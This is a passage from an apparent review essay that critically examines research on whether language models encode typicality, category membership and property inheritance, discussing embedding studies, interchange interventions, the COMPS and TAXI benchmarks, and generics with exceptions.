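Shani and colleagues digitised the ratings from three classic studies: Rosch's 1973 study, with 48 items, her 1975 study, with 552, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's, with 449. The combined set has 1,049 items in 34 categories. They studied models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, as well as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector. They left out closed models such as GPT-5 because the method needs access to a model's vectors.

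They took two kinds of vector for each item. A static embedding is the vector a model looks up for an input token, before any processing. A contextual embedding is the state in a later layer, here after the model has read "This is a robin." If a word had several tokens, they averaged the vectors.

They then used k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector lies close to the average of its group, without using the human categories. Shani and colleagues compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing an item's group helps predict its human category, corrected for chance. It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than random ones.

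The average was about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, so larger models weren't reliably better.

The figure of 0.45 is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the static scores for separate datasets lie between 0.16 and 0.27 for BERT-large and below 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B. The same table has negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so the table must contain at least one error. The result for the best layer doesn't depend on this table.

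A score of 0.55 still leaves many items in the wrong group, and the totals don't show which ones. If k-means put penguins with the fish but kept robins with the birds, the sorting itself would show an effect of typicality.

### Ranking the members

Shani and colleagues measured typicality as the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". They compared these cosines with the human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives some of their results for Rosch's 1975 ratings.

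| Model | Static embeddings | Layer that sorts categories best |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.35 | Has only one vector per word |
| GloVe | 0.33 | Has only one vector per word |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Phi-2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

With static embeddings, every next-token model, the kind behind chatbots, had a correlation below 0.17 with these ratings. Shani and colleagues write that typicality is systematically weaker at the layers that sort categories best, but their tables show more mixed results. On the 1975 ratings, 13 of the 24 next-token models in both tables have a higher correlation at that layer than with static embeddings. They also chose the layer by how well it sorts categories, so another layer might match the typicality ratings better.

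They explain the weak correlations by compression. Their measure of a grouping's cost is

L = I + β × D,

where I is the information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is, D is the average squared distance from an item to the average of its group, and β sets the balance between them. The groups found by k-means had a lower cost than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency over fine distinctions of meaning. However, k-means looks for groups that make D small, while people didn't form their categories to suit a model's vectors. At least part of the difference therefore comes from the method, and it doesn't show that the models have discarded typicality.

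### What a weak correlation can mean

Shani and colleagues mention the bat as an atypical bird in Rosch's 1973 data, but a bat isn't a bird. The list has about six items per category. If people rated the bat lowest, an encoding that separated it from the other five and treated those five birds as equal would have a correlation of about 0.65 with their ratings. A strict encoding should produce a clearly positive correlation whenever the list includes a non-member. A correlation near zero suggests that the measure misses some of the information about membership, so it is poor evidence that the members are equal. Including the bat also makes a strong correlation ambiguous, because it could reflect membership alone.

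The correlations also seem to combine all the categories. On the 1975 ratings, the tables mark 0.084 as statistically significant and 0.082 as not significant, which is the cutoff expected for about 550 items. Combining categories can lower the correlation if some category names are closer to all their members than others are. Suppose people rate one bird as very typical, one as fairly typical and one as slightly typical, and do the same for three tools. If the cosines are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 for the birds and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 for the tools, the order is perfect within each category, but the correlation over all six items is only 0.48.

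Similarity to a category name is a doubtful measure of typicality. "Feather" may be close to "bird" because the words occur together, and "bird" need not lie in the middle of the words for birds. The table captions describe a different measure, similarity to the average of the items. According to the captions, higher human scores mean *less* typical items, in which case agreement should give negative correlations. But the discussion treats positive correlations as agreement, so the scores were presumably reversed.

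Several other features of words could hide a gradient:

- **Frequency.** "Robin" is a more common word than "emu", and a word's frequency can affect its vector. Shani and colleagues report no correction for this.
- **Several senses.** The items have a median of two senses in WordNet, but "saw" has 28 and "running" has 52. Shani and colleagues conclude that ambiguity can't explain their results. Their appendix counts the senses but doesn't repeat the correlations without the ambiguous words.
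- **Word pieces.** Llama splits the items into 2.19 tokens on average. An average of the input vectors for "ostr" and "ich" has no obvious reason to represent an ostrich. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma splits the items less often and doesn't do clearly better.

A word's vector also depends on the prompt. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) changed a neutral prompt about a word into one about its category, its sensory properties or another aspect. Each word's vector moved in its own direction, and no single direction accounted for more than about 15 per cent of the variation in these movements. They didn't test typicality, but their result means that the vector after "This is a robin" is only one of many a model can produce for "robin". Shani and colleagues tried eight prompts, including "A typical {word}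 would be", but their appendix compares the prompts by how well the resulting vectors sort the items into categories.

In a follow-up study, *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared words using sparse autoencoder features instead of cosines. They divided the number of features active for both words by the number active for either. For most categories, the correlation between this overlap and human typicality was close to zero. They calculated the correlation separately for each category, so combining categories can't be the only reason for weak results. Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model.

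They also found a reason to distrust the overlap. Adding an adjective to a noun turned off some of the features that were active for the noun alone, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Absorption could also keep the bird feature from activating for a penguin. Two words may therefore share few active features even if the model represents both as full members of the same category.

### The same models with a different measure

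Earlier researchers had found stronger correlations by using a model's predictions instead of its vectors. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and measured the probability of "bird". The correlations with 565 of Rosch's 1975 ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 in this test, and from 0.27 to 0.45 in a second test about inferences from a member to its category.

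*How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024), a later study of typicality, puts the highest correlations in this work at about 0.40, for the larger versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2, and reports an average of 0.29 for word2vec in still earlier research. Shani and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 for RoBERTa-large on Rosch's 1975 ratings. The item lists differ slightly, but a gap this large suggests that much of the weakness in their result comes from how they measured typicality in the model.

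The probability of "bird" is also an imperfect measure of membership. Writers may follow "A penguin is a" with "flightless bird", which lowers the probability that the *next* word is "bird", even though a penguin is still a bird. Misra and colleagues also tested a much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous four. Its correlation with typicality was the weakest but close to those of several neural models, so common phrases may explain a substantial part of the effect.

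A model can give the category name a higher probability for typical members and still be less confident about them. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) confirmed that the probability of the category name rises with typicality in nearly all categories. It also found that models that fill in blanks were more uncertain about atypical members, while models that predict the next word were more uncertain about typical ones. One suggested reason is that people seldom write anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird."

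Researchers can ask newer chatbots directly how typical an item is. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate items in eight categories from 1 to 10. They averaged ten ratings per item and compared the resulting order with how often people named each item when listing members of the category. The average correlation was 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese, for which the human data came from children. Agreement was good for animals and generally poor for professions, vegetables and vehicles.

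These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Shani and colleagues, because the model, the items and the human task all differ. The prompt also explained typicality using robins and penguins, and a chatbot may have learned from written discussions of typicality which items people consider good examples. The ratings show that the model can report a human-like order, at least in some languages, but not that it uses this order when classifying items.

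*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested models in Italian without asking for ratings. It compared the probabilities that models gave to text about two members of the same category, to see whether the more typical one scored higher. The models chose correctly more often when the two members differed more in how readily people thought of them.

Vectors can also contain graded information that a comparison with the category name would miss. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used vectors from a language model to predict ratings of properties, such as the speed of different animals. The median correlation across 52 combinations of category and property was 0.82. This is some evidence against the view that models represent all animals alike, though speed is not the same as typicality.

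The whitening that Park and colleagues apply may remove some information about typicality. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) projected words onto 28 directions for semantic features and compared the projections with survey ratings. Whitening reduced the average correlation by about 20 per cent. Someone looking for typicality in Park and colleagues' space should therefore repeat the test with the original vectors.

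### Why nearly every model names the oak

Models strongly favour certain members when they have to name just one. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95 per cent for tools and "carrot" 92 per cent for vegetables. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of the answers given.

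The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data. Among trees, only 31 per cent of people named the oak first. Word frequency doesn't explain which answer the models gave most often, because that answer was the most common word in general use, out of all their answers, in only 14 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", for instance, but it made up only four of 828 answers.

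The prompt calls for one member, so a model has to favor some answer even if every candidate belongs fully to the category. A person asked for an odd number may likewise say 7 without doubting that 447 is odd. Favoring other answers over "elm" therefore doesn't show that the models represent an elm as only slightly a tree.

The size of the preference also depends on training that has little to do with trees. Parikh tested saved versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, from different stages of its training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, raised the share of its answers that matched the most common ones in the census from 23 to 54 per cent. Part of this rise came from the model learning to answer questions. When Parikh compared the probabilities of the main candidate answers, the most common census answer was the most probable in 68 per cent of categories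 both before and after fine-tuning.

The census isn't even a good measure of typicality below first place. Shani and colleagues cite the orange as a prototypical fruit in Rosch's ratings, and 14 per cent of people named it first, but it made up only three of the models' 828 answers. Asking for atypical members produces different common answers. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit" in an earlier round, 44 per cent of the answers were "durian" and 34 per cent "rambutan", both of which are unusual but still fruits.

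### Separating typicality from certainty about membership

McCloskey and Glucksberg's data include both typicality and people's certainty about membership, so researchers could use them to separate the two. Shani and colleagues correlated their models only with the typicality ratings. None of the other studies above compares a model with both measures, and the uncertainty in the artificial populations is the models' rather than people's.

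A researcher could first test only items that everyone accepts as members. If a model's measure of membership still falls as typicality falls, doubt about whether the items belong can't be the reason, although word frequency might be. The researcher could then test whether, for borderline items such as bookends, the measure is a better predictor than typicality of the share of people who accept them as furniture. It helps that certainty doesn't rise steadily with typicality, since people are also sure that cucumbers aren't furniture.

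Each item would need two measurements from the model: its projection onto a membership direction fitted without that item, and its similarity to an average member. An invented two-dimensional example shows how these can differ. The first coordinate represents membership in "bird", the second represents everything else, and the average bird is at (3, 0).

| Animal | Vector | Projection onto the bird direction | Distance from the average bird |
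|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Penguin | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 |
| Bat | (0, 1) | 0 | 3.2 |

The robin and the penguin are equally birds, but the robin is more typical. The bat is closer to the average bird than the penguin is, yet the projection correctly excludes it. A model with this arrangement would have both a strict boundary and a typicality gradient, much as people do for odd numbers.

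If the model instead uses Hampton's single scale of similarity, penguins should project less far than robins, and borderline items should lie near the cut-off. If all clear members project equally far while their distances follow the human ratings, that would be evidence that the model doesn't use a single scale.

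## Do models pass a category's properties down to atypical members?

A model's vectors may encode which birds are typical even if typicality doesn't affect how the model reasons. We can test whether it does by telling a model something new about birds and asking whether it also holds for robins and for penguins. A model that relies only on category membership should attribute the property to both equally, while one that relies on similarity should attribute it more readily to robins, as people did when Sloman gave them problems of this kind.

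In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) gave such problems to language models. They then looked for the part of a model's internal state that controls the answer.

### Are robins daxable?

Training data includes a lot about whether penguins fly, so a question about flight may test only memory. Rodriguez and colleagues instead told a model that birds have an invented property, being "daxable", and asked a yes-or-no question about whether robins are daxable too. The training data has nothing about being daxable, so the answer has to come from how the model relates robins to birds.

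They took the categories from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday object concepts, and formed 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, such as "toy" and "doll". For each category they added as many non-members as it had members, bringing the total to 4,032 pairs. Half of these non-members were the objects most similar to the category, and half were the least similar.

They did this twice, with two measures of similarity. The first compares a language model's vectors for word senses, so the bat that flies and the bat that hits balls have separate vectors. The second, SPoSE, is based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. On this measure, the eagle has a similarity of 0.95 to "bird", the bee 0.92, the pelican 0.90, the gazelle 0.87, the penguin 0.82 and the cabinet 0.08. A model that used only this similarity would pass "daxable" to bees and gazelles before penguins.

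The table gives the results for four open models. Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of pairs for which the model favoured "yes" for a member or "no" for a non-member. The correlation is the Spearman correlation between the probability of "yes" (relative to "no") and the similarity of the pair.

| Model | Sensitivity, word senses | Sensitivity, SPoSE | Correlation, word senses | Correlation, SPoSE |
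|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Guessing would give a sensitivity of 0.5, so all four models clearly used something related to membership. Their answers also depended on the property. When the question was about a different property, as in "birds are daxable" followed by "robins have feps", the models favoured "no" in 83 to 98 per cent of cases.

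The members are the same in both sets of pairs, so the lower sensitivity with SPoSE must come from the non-members. Since non-members make up half the pairs, the five-point gap for Gemma 2 9B means its error rate on them is about ten points higher with SPoSE. The models seem to make more errors on non-members that people find similar to a category than on non-members with similar word vectors.

### A strict model would also correlate with similarity

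The correlations look like evidence of typicality, but they combine members with non-members, so membership alone could produce them, as with the bat in Rosch's list of birds. Suppose that we add a duck and a sofa to the six examples above, and rank all eight by similarity to "bird":

eagle, bee, duck, pelican, gazelle, penguin, sofa, cabinet.

Suppose a model gives all four birds the same high probability of being daxable, the bee and gazelle a lower one, and the furniture the lowest. Its probabilities still have a correlation of 0.62 with similarity, within the range of 0.59 to 0.68 that Rodriguez and colleagues found with SPoSE.

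Rodriguez and colleagues split each category's pairs at the median similarity, counting members and non-members together, so the effect of typicality can be examined by comparing the more similar members with the less similar ones. The models gave "yes" a higher average probability for the more similar members, but the average was mostly above 0.5 for both groups. The average for the more similar non-members was seldom above 0.5, except in Llama 3 8B with SPoSE. On average, membership determined which answer the models favoured, and similarity affected how strongly they favoured it.

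Their examples from Gemma 2 9B show the pattern. The garden tools use SPoSE similarity and the sea animals use word senses.

| Category | Similar member | Less similar member | Similar non-member | Dissimilar non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden tool | Shovel, 0.99 | Hose, 0.76 | Spear, 0.55 | Ham, 0.01 |
| Sea animal | Whale, 0.99 | Coral, 0.74 | Aquarium, 0.42 | Rack, 0.05 |

Many people would hesitate to call a hose a tool or a coral an animal, but not to call a penguin a bird. The lower probabilities for hoses and corals could therefore come from doubt about membership rather than weaker inheritance. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't ask the models whether coral is a sea animal, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

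Another difficulty is that the premise "Birds are daxable" has no "all", so a model can treat it as a generic, which allows exceptions. The model can then assign a probability of 1 to penguins being birds but a lower probability to their being daxable, because being daxable might have something to do with flying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 per cent of the typical properties of birds hold for robins and 90 per cent hold for penguins. A sensible reasoner who knows nothing else about the property should be 99 per cent confident that robins are daxable and 90 per cent confident that penguins are.

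So a strict link from penguin to bird, combined with a default about the property, can produce the same gradient as a weak link. The premise "all birds are daxable", like those Sloman used, would remove this ambiguity.

### Swapping part of a model's state

To find out what produces the answers, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method by Atticus Geiger and others. It searches for a subspace (a set of directions) that plays a particular role in the model's computation.

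1. **State a hypothesis.** Here, the model works out whether B is a kind of A and whether the two properties match, and it answers "yes" only if both are true.
2. **Choose two prompts.** The base prompt asks whether orchids are daxable given that birds are, so the answer should be "no". The source prompt asks the same about robins, so the answer should be "yes".
3. **Find a subspace.** At a chosen layer and word, the method learns which part of the state to copy from the source to the base so that the final answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.
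4. **Test it on new prompts.** The researcher copies only that part, leaves the rest of the base state alone, and lets the model finish its computation.

The method has to learn new axes because a model might not store membership in a single coordinate. Suppose a state has two coordinates, whose sum represents membership and whose difference represents everything else. The robin prompt produces the state (4, 2), with a sum of 6 and a difference of 2. The orchid prompt produces (−2, 0), with a sum of −2 and a difference of −2. Giving the orchid prompt the robin's membership and nothing else requires a sum of 6 and a difference of −2, so the new state is (2, 4). Copying only the robin's first coordinate would give (4, 0), which also changes the difference from −2 to 4.

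A subspace's score is the share of new prompt pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the hypothesis. The properties match in both prompts, so the base should always take on the source's correct answer. In about half of random prompt pairs, the two answers are already the same, so a swap with no effect would score about 0.5.

The best subspaces scored 0.86 to 0.90 with the word-sense pairs and 0.80 to 0.85 with the SPoSE pairs. These scores are close to the models' taxonomic sensitivities, so the swaps conveyed the right answer about as reliably as the models gave it without them. Swaps at the last token of the second noun had a strong effect around layer 10 in Mistral and between layers 10 and 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Swaps at the first noun had little effect, as expected, because a model that reads from left to right has not yet processed the second noun at that point.

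A flexible method might make a model give any answer. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the method to make the model produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". The scores were always lower than for "yes" and "no", so the main result depends at least partly on something the model already computes.

### Does the subspace carry membership or similarity?

Members usually resemble their category, so a subspace that carried only similarity could still do well. To separate membership from similarity, Rodriguez and colleagues used conflicting pairs (members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity).

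First, they trained the method only on pairs where membership and similarity agree, such as similar members and dissimilar non-members. A membership rule and a similarity rule both fit this training data. When they tested the subspaces it found on pairs where the two rules conflict, the scores dropped substantially in all four models and at every position. So the search tended to find similarity when the data allowed both. This doesn't rule out a separate subspace for membership, since the training data didn't favor membership over similarity.

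They then trained the method on all kinds of pairs, where only membership gives the right answer every time. The table compares the best scores on all kinds of pairs with those on conflicting pairs alone.

| Model | Word senses, all pairs | Word senses, conflicting pairs | SPoSE, all pairs | SPoSE, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
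| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The scores fell again, most clearly with SPoSE. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models' representations.

However, the models may also get more conflicting pairs wrong without any intervention. With SPoSE, 347 of the 1,018 test items, about a third, were conflicting pairs. Gemma 2 9B was right on 85 per cent of all its SPoSE pairs. If it was right on 95 per cent of the non-conflicting pairs, it was right on only about 66 per cent of the conflicting ones, close to the score of 0.67 after the swap. The swap could therefore be accurately copying a membership judgement that is sometimes wrong.

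So a model could judge membership as a sharp yes or no and still make more mistakes where similarity is misleading. Researchers could check this by repeating the test on conflicting pairs that the model answers correctly without a swap. If the drop disappeared, the evidence for entanglement would be much weaker.

The scores also record only which answer is more probable, so they can't show whether the model treats all members equally. A more direct test would copy the subspace from a robin prompt and, separately, from a penguin prompt into the same base prompt. If both raised the probability of "yes" by the same amount, the result would support a strict encoding. If the robin prompt raised it more, the subspace would carry something graded, but because the premise is worded as a generic, the test couldn't determine whether that was membership or the property.

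### From robins back up to birds

Strict subsumption works in only one direction. If all birds are daxable, then robins are, but robins could be daxable even if other birds are not. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore swapped the nouns in the member pairs and counted how often the model's answer changed from "yes" to "no". The answer changed in 24 per cent of cases for Gemma 2 2B, 37 per cent for Mistral, 38 per cent for Llama and 49 per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

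Answering "yes" in the reverse direction is sometimes reasonable, because people also generalise from robins to birds, although the conclusion is uncertain. The figures also depend on the prompt, and the rate for Gemma 2 2B rose from 24 to 55 per cent with a different one.

The subspaces give a somewhat clearer result. Rodriguez and colleagues took swaps that had correctly changed "no" to "yes", reversed the nouns in both prompts, and checked whether the swap still produced "yes". At the second noun in Gemma 2 9B, it did so in only 7 to 8 per cent of cases, so this subspace responds to more than whether two nouns are related. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 71 to 77 per cent. Because similarity is symmetric, it alone can't easily explain the Gemma 2 9B result.

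*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) used probes to test whether Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 encode the direction of a relation. Accuracy on "animal" as the more general term for "dog" fell by only 0.07 to 0.09 when the test reversed the words and the correct label. But the models encoded the link to the more general term better than the reverse link.

### Wugs, daxes and distractors

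A model that can pass properties down may not do so reliably. The best-known test of this, COMPS, compares sentences that differ in one respect (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022). A model should give "a robin can fly" a higher probability than "a penguin can fly". A harder version uses an invented animal, a wug, so that the model can't rely on stored facts about it. The model should give "can fly" a higher probability after "a wug is a robin" than after "a wug is a penguin".

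The hardest version uses two invented animals. The model reads that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, and should then be more likely to continue with "can fly" after "a wug" than after "a dax". For a conclusion about one animal, Misra and colleagues put the sentence about the other either before the relevant sentence or between the relevant sentence and the conclusion.

| Test on animals | Average accuracy of 22 models |
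|---|---|
| Familiar animals | 67.1% |
| One invented animal | 68.9% |
| Two invented animals, distractor first | 59.2% |
| Two invented animals, distractor in between | 47.2% |

With the distractor in between, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, scored 26 points below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. It tended to attach the property to the animal mentioned most recently. Among models that predict the next token, this problem got worse with size. The GPT-3 models also scored below chance on a small version of the test.

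Models sometimes chose correctly for the invented animal, the wug, without knowing the fact they needed, so the result in the second row is less impressive than it looks. When they wrongly preferred "a penguin can fly" to "a robin can fly", or made a similar mistake, they still chose correctly for the wug 41 per cent of the time.

These models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Researchers still use the test, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) includes it in its evaluations of models trained on limited text. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) translated the version with familiar concepts into 17 languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B. When the model had to identify a toaster as the item used for heating food, it did well if the wrong answer was a wren but worse if it was a coffee maker. Similar concepts still caused errors in this newer model, but this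 version doesn't test inheritance because it has no invented category member.

### Following a chain of links

A penguin should inherit the properties of animals as well as birds, which requires "is a" to be transitive. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested whether this holds in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They took chains of three concepts from WordNet, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact, and represented each pair by joining the vectors of its two words end to end. They classified each new pair by copying the label of the closest pair in a set of examples.

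This method classified 72.6 per cent of pairs correctly. When it detected both links in a chain, it also detected the link between the two ends 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 100 per cent expected in a strict hierarchy.

The classifier may cause part of the shortfall. The squared distance between two joined pairs is the sum of the squared distances between their first words and between their second words, so the classifier never compares the two words within a pair. It may accept "robin" and "bird" because "sparrow" and "bird" is a known example nearby. Such a rule need not be transitive, regardless of what BERT represents.

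A model's answers can show the problem without a classifier. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2022 result in which the question-answering model Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. Sparrows are typical birds and do have feet, so neither atypicality nor a real exception can explain the last answer.

### If a cobra were a dog

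Another way to test inheritance is to change a member's category and see whether its properties change too. If a model works out what cobras do partly from the fact that they are snakes, then moving "cobra" into the category "dog" should make the model say that cobras bark.

Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, made 976 such changes to Llama 2 7B, involving 41 categories and 183 properties. Of their three methods, fine-tuning trains the model further on the new fact, ROME makes a targeted change to its weights, and the third puts the change in the prompt, beginning with "Imagine that". They then asked multiple-choice questions about properties they had not mentioned.

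| | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the new category | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | Not measured |
| Gains properties that only the new category has | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Keeps properties that both categories share | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Random answers would score about 0.25 on the properties, so fine-tuning changed the category without passing anything down. The other two methods passed down fewer than half of the new properties. The high scores in the last row are weaker evidence of inheritance, because the model scored 0.78 on those questions before any change.

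Powell and colleagues also report that atypical members are easier to edit than typical ones, scoring 0.45 against 0.40 with ROME. But they use "atypical" to mean rare. Their typical dog is the Labrador and their atypical one is the Pekingese, and the typical names appear about ten times as often in a large collection of text. The result suggests that a category has more influence when the model has fewer stored facts about the member. It doesn't show how well models pass bird properties down to penguins compared with robins.

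Some of the apparent failures could also be reasonable defaults. If someone tells you that cobras are dogs, you might conclude that they are dogs without legs, because what you know about cobras is more specific than what you know about dogs. TAXI counts that answer as a mistake, but most people in the study gave the expected answers, so they seem to have let the new category replace what they knew about the animal.

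Later work on editing has mostly tested facts about people and other entities, not categories. RippleEdits, a widely used benchmark, tests whether an edit also changes the facts that depend on it. In *SUIT* (2025), three editing methods scored between 0.19 and 0.26 on the logical consequences of 100 edits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) found that typical methods correctly updated about 63 per cent of the facts that should change, but disturbed about 65 per cent of those that shouldn't. Because editing methods are this imprecise, a property missing after an edit may be due to the method rather than to how the model represents categories.

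### Categories that nobody names

Using invented categories prevents facts learned earlier from affecting the results. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree with three levels of branching. Entities on the same branch shared properties, and those on the same smaller branch shared more. The researchers turned these properties into sentences and mixed them into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The sentences made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens.

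The sentences gave each entity's properties but never stated that one thing "is a" member of another. Sobotka and colleagues also taught the models one extra property of a single entity. For that entity's closest neighbour, the models then gave this property a higher probability than comparable properties from other branches. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from training. In OLMo 2 1B, an algorithm could rebuild the whole tree from the entities' vectors.

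A model can therefore learn to extend properties along a hierarchy without any explicit "is a" link. This fits Sloman's proposal that overlapping features can take the place of a stored taxonomy. But the experiment tests how a property spreads from one member to another, not from a category to its members. Entities on the same branch of this tree are also always the most similar, so the experiment, unlike the conflicting pairs, can't separate the effect of membership from that of similarity.

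With the same amount of data, larger models extended properties *less* along the tree. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that these models memorise each fact quickly and so have less need to represent what the entities have in common. The largest had seven billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger models. In two models with about a billion parameters, a prompt could also override the learned grouping. When it contained enough sentences that implied a different tree, the models extended a new property along that tree.

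The paper acknowledges that real categories admit exceptions and that the ones it uses do not. An obvious extension would be to train a model on a counterpart of the warm-blooded penguin, an atypical entity that lacks one of its branch's shared properties, and test whether it still inherits the extra property.

### Failing to inherit and declining to inherit

A model's answer that a penguin lacks some property of birds may be a mistake or a correctly identified exception, depending on the question.

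| Question | Reasonable answer | What "no" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Given that all birds are daxable, are penguins? | Yes | A failure to inherit, perhaps because penguins are atypical |
| Given that birds are daxable, are penguins? | Probably | Either doubt about membership or too much caution about a default |
| Can penguins fly? | No | Knowledge of an exception, which may be a stored fact |
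| Do sparrows have feet? | Yes | A failure that has nothing to do with atypicality |

COMPS can't always distinguish between these cases. A model gets the robin and penguin item right if it assigns flight a higher probability for a wug that is a robin than for one that is a penguin. It could do this because it has learned that penguins can't fly, or because it passes every property of birds less readily to penguins.

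Testing a second property can distinguish the two explanations. Typicality would make both flight and feathers somewhat less likely for the penguin-like wug, while a known exception would rule out flight without making feathers less likely.

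## How do models reason when exceptions are stated in words?

If a prompt mentions no exceptions, a model can only rely on what it learned about them in training. Researchers can also state an exception in the prompt, for example by telling a model that birds fly and penguins don't, then asking what follows. To answer correctly, the model has to read "birds fly" as a generic, and generics are harder to interpret than they look.

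### Ducks lay eggs, but ducks are not female

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie collected cases that count against reading "birds fly" as short for "most birds fly". People accept "mosquitoes carry disease", although few mosquitoes do. They also accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", even though more ducks are female than lay eggs, since only females lay and some are too young. So no percentage cut-off can allow the sentence about eggs and exclude the one about females.

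| Sentence | Do people accept it? | Members with the property | Can you assume it of an unfamiliar member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares have four sides | Yes | All | Yes, without exception |
| Birds fly | Yes | Most | Yes, by default |
| Ducks lay eggs | Yes | Fertile adult females | Only if it is an adult female |
| Mosquitoes carry disease | Yes | Few | No |
| Ducks are female | No | About half | No |
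| Canadians are right-handed | No | Most | Yes, as a bet |

Danger seems to be one reason people accept a generic about a rare property. Kirkpatrick and Sterken give "pit bulls attack children" as another example. A test of default reasoning has to avoid such sentences, because a model that does not conclude that a particular pit bull attacks children has made no mistake.

### From "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs"

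Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg reported in 2011 that people tend to accept generics even when "all" is added, as in "all ducks lay eggs", though one drake is enough to refute that sentence. They called this the generic overgeneralisation effect. They proposed that generics are the mind's default way of generalising, and that falling back on a generic takes less effort than checking what "all" requires.

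This affects how we read some older experiments. Hampton expected most of his students to say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. But if people overgeneralise, some might have said yes and still denied that a car seat is furniture.

Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the same effect in BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. They put a blank before a generic, as in "___ lions have manes", and checked how high the models ranked "all", "every", "most", "many", "some" and "few". The score for a sentence is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked of these words, so fourth place scores 0.25. For properties that most members of a category have, such as tigers' stripes, BERT averaged 0.34 and RoBERTa 0.43. For minority properties, such as lions' manes, both averaged about 0.33. After further training on facts about animals,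 all four averages fell to between 0.13 and 0.16.

Ralethe and Buys conclude that the models overgeneralise and that the added facts reduce the effect. Their measure doesn't support this well, because it counts "some" as overgeneralisation, and "some lions have manes" is true. RoBERTa's top prediction for that sentence was "some", and BERT's was "all". After the extra training, BERT's top prediction became "mountain", which lowers the score but makes the sentence false, since mountain lions have no manes.

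### Exceptions mistaken for contradictions

An exception doesn't contradict a generic, but Allaway and colleagues found signs that language software of the time treated it as if it did. They built a system that generates exceptions and conforming cases for 653 generics. Exceptions were harder to generate. The system's top-ranked exception was valid for 63 per cent of the generics, and its top-ranked conforming case was valid for 91 per cent. The figures for GPT-3 were 52 and 76 per cent.

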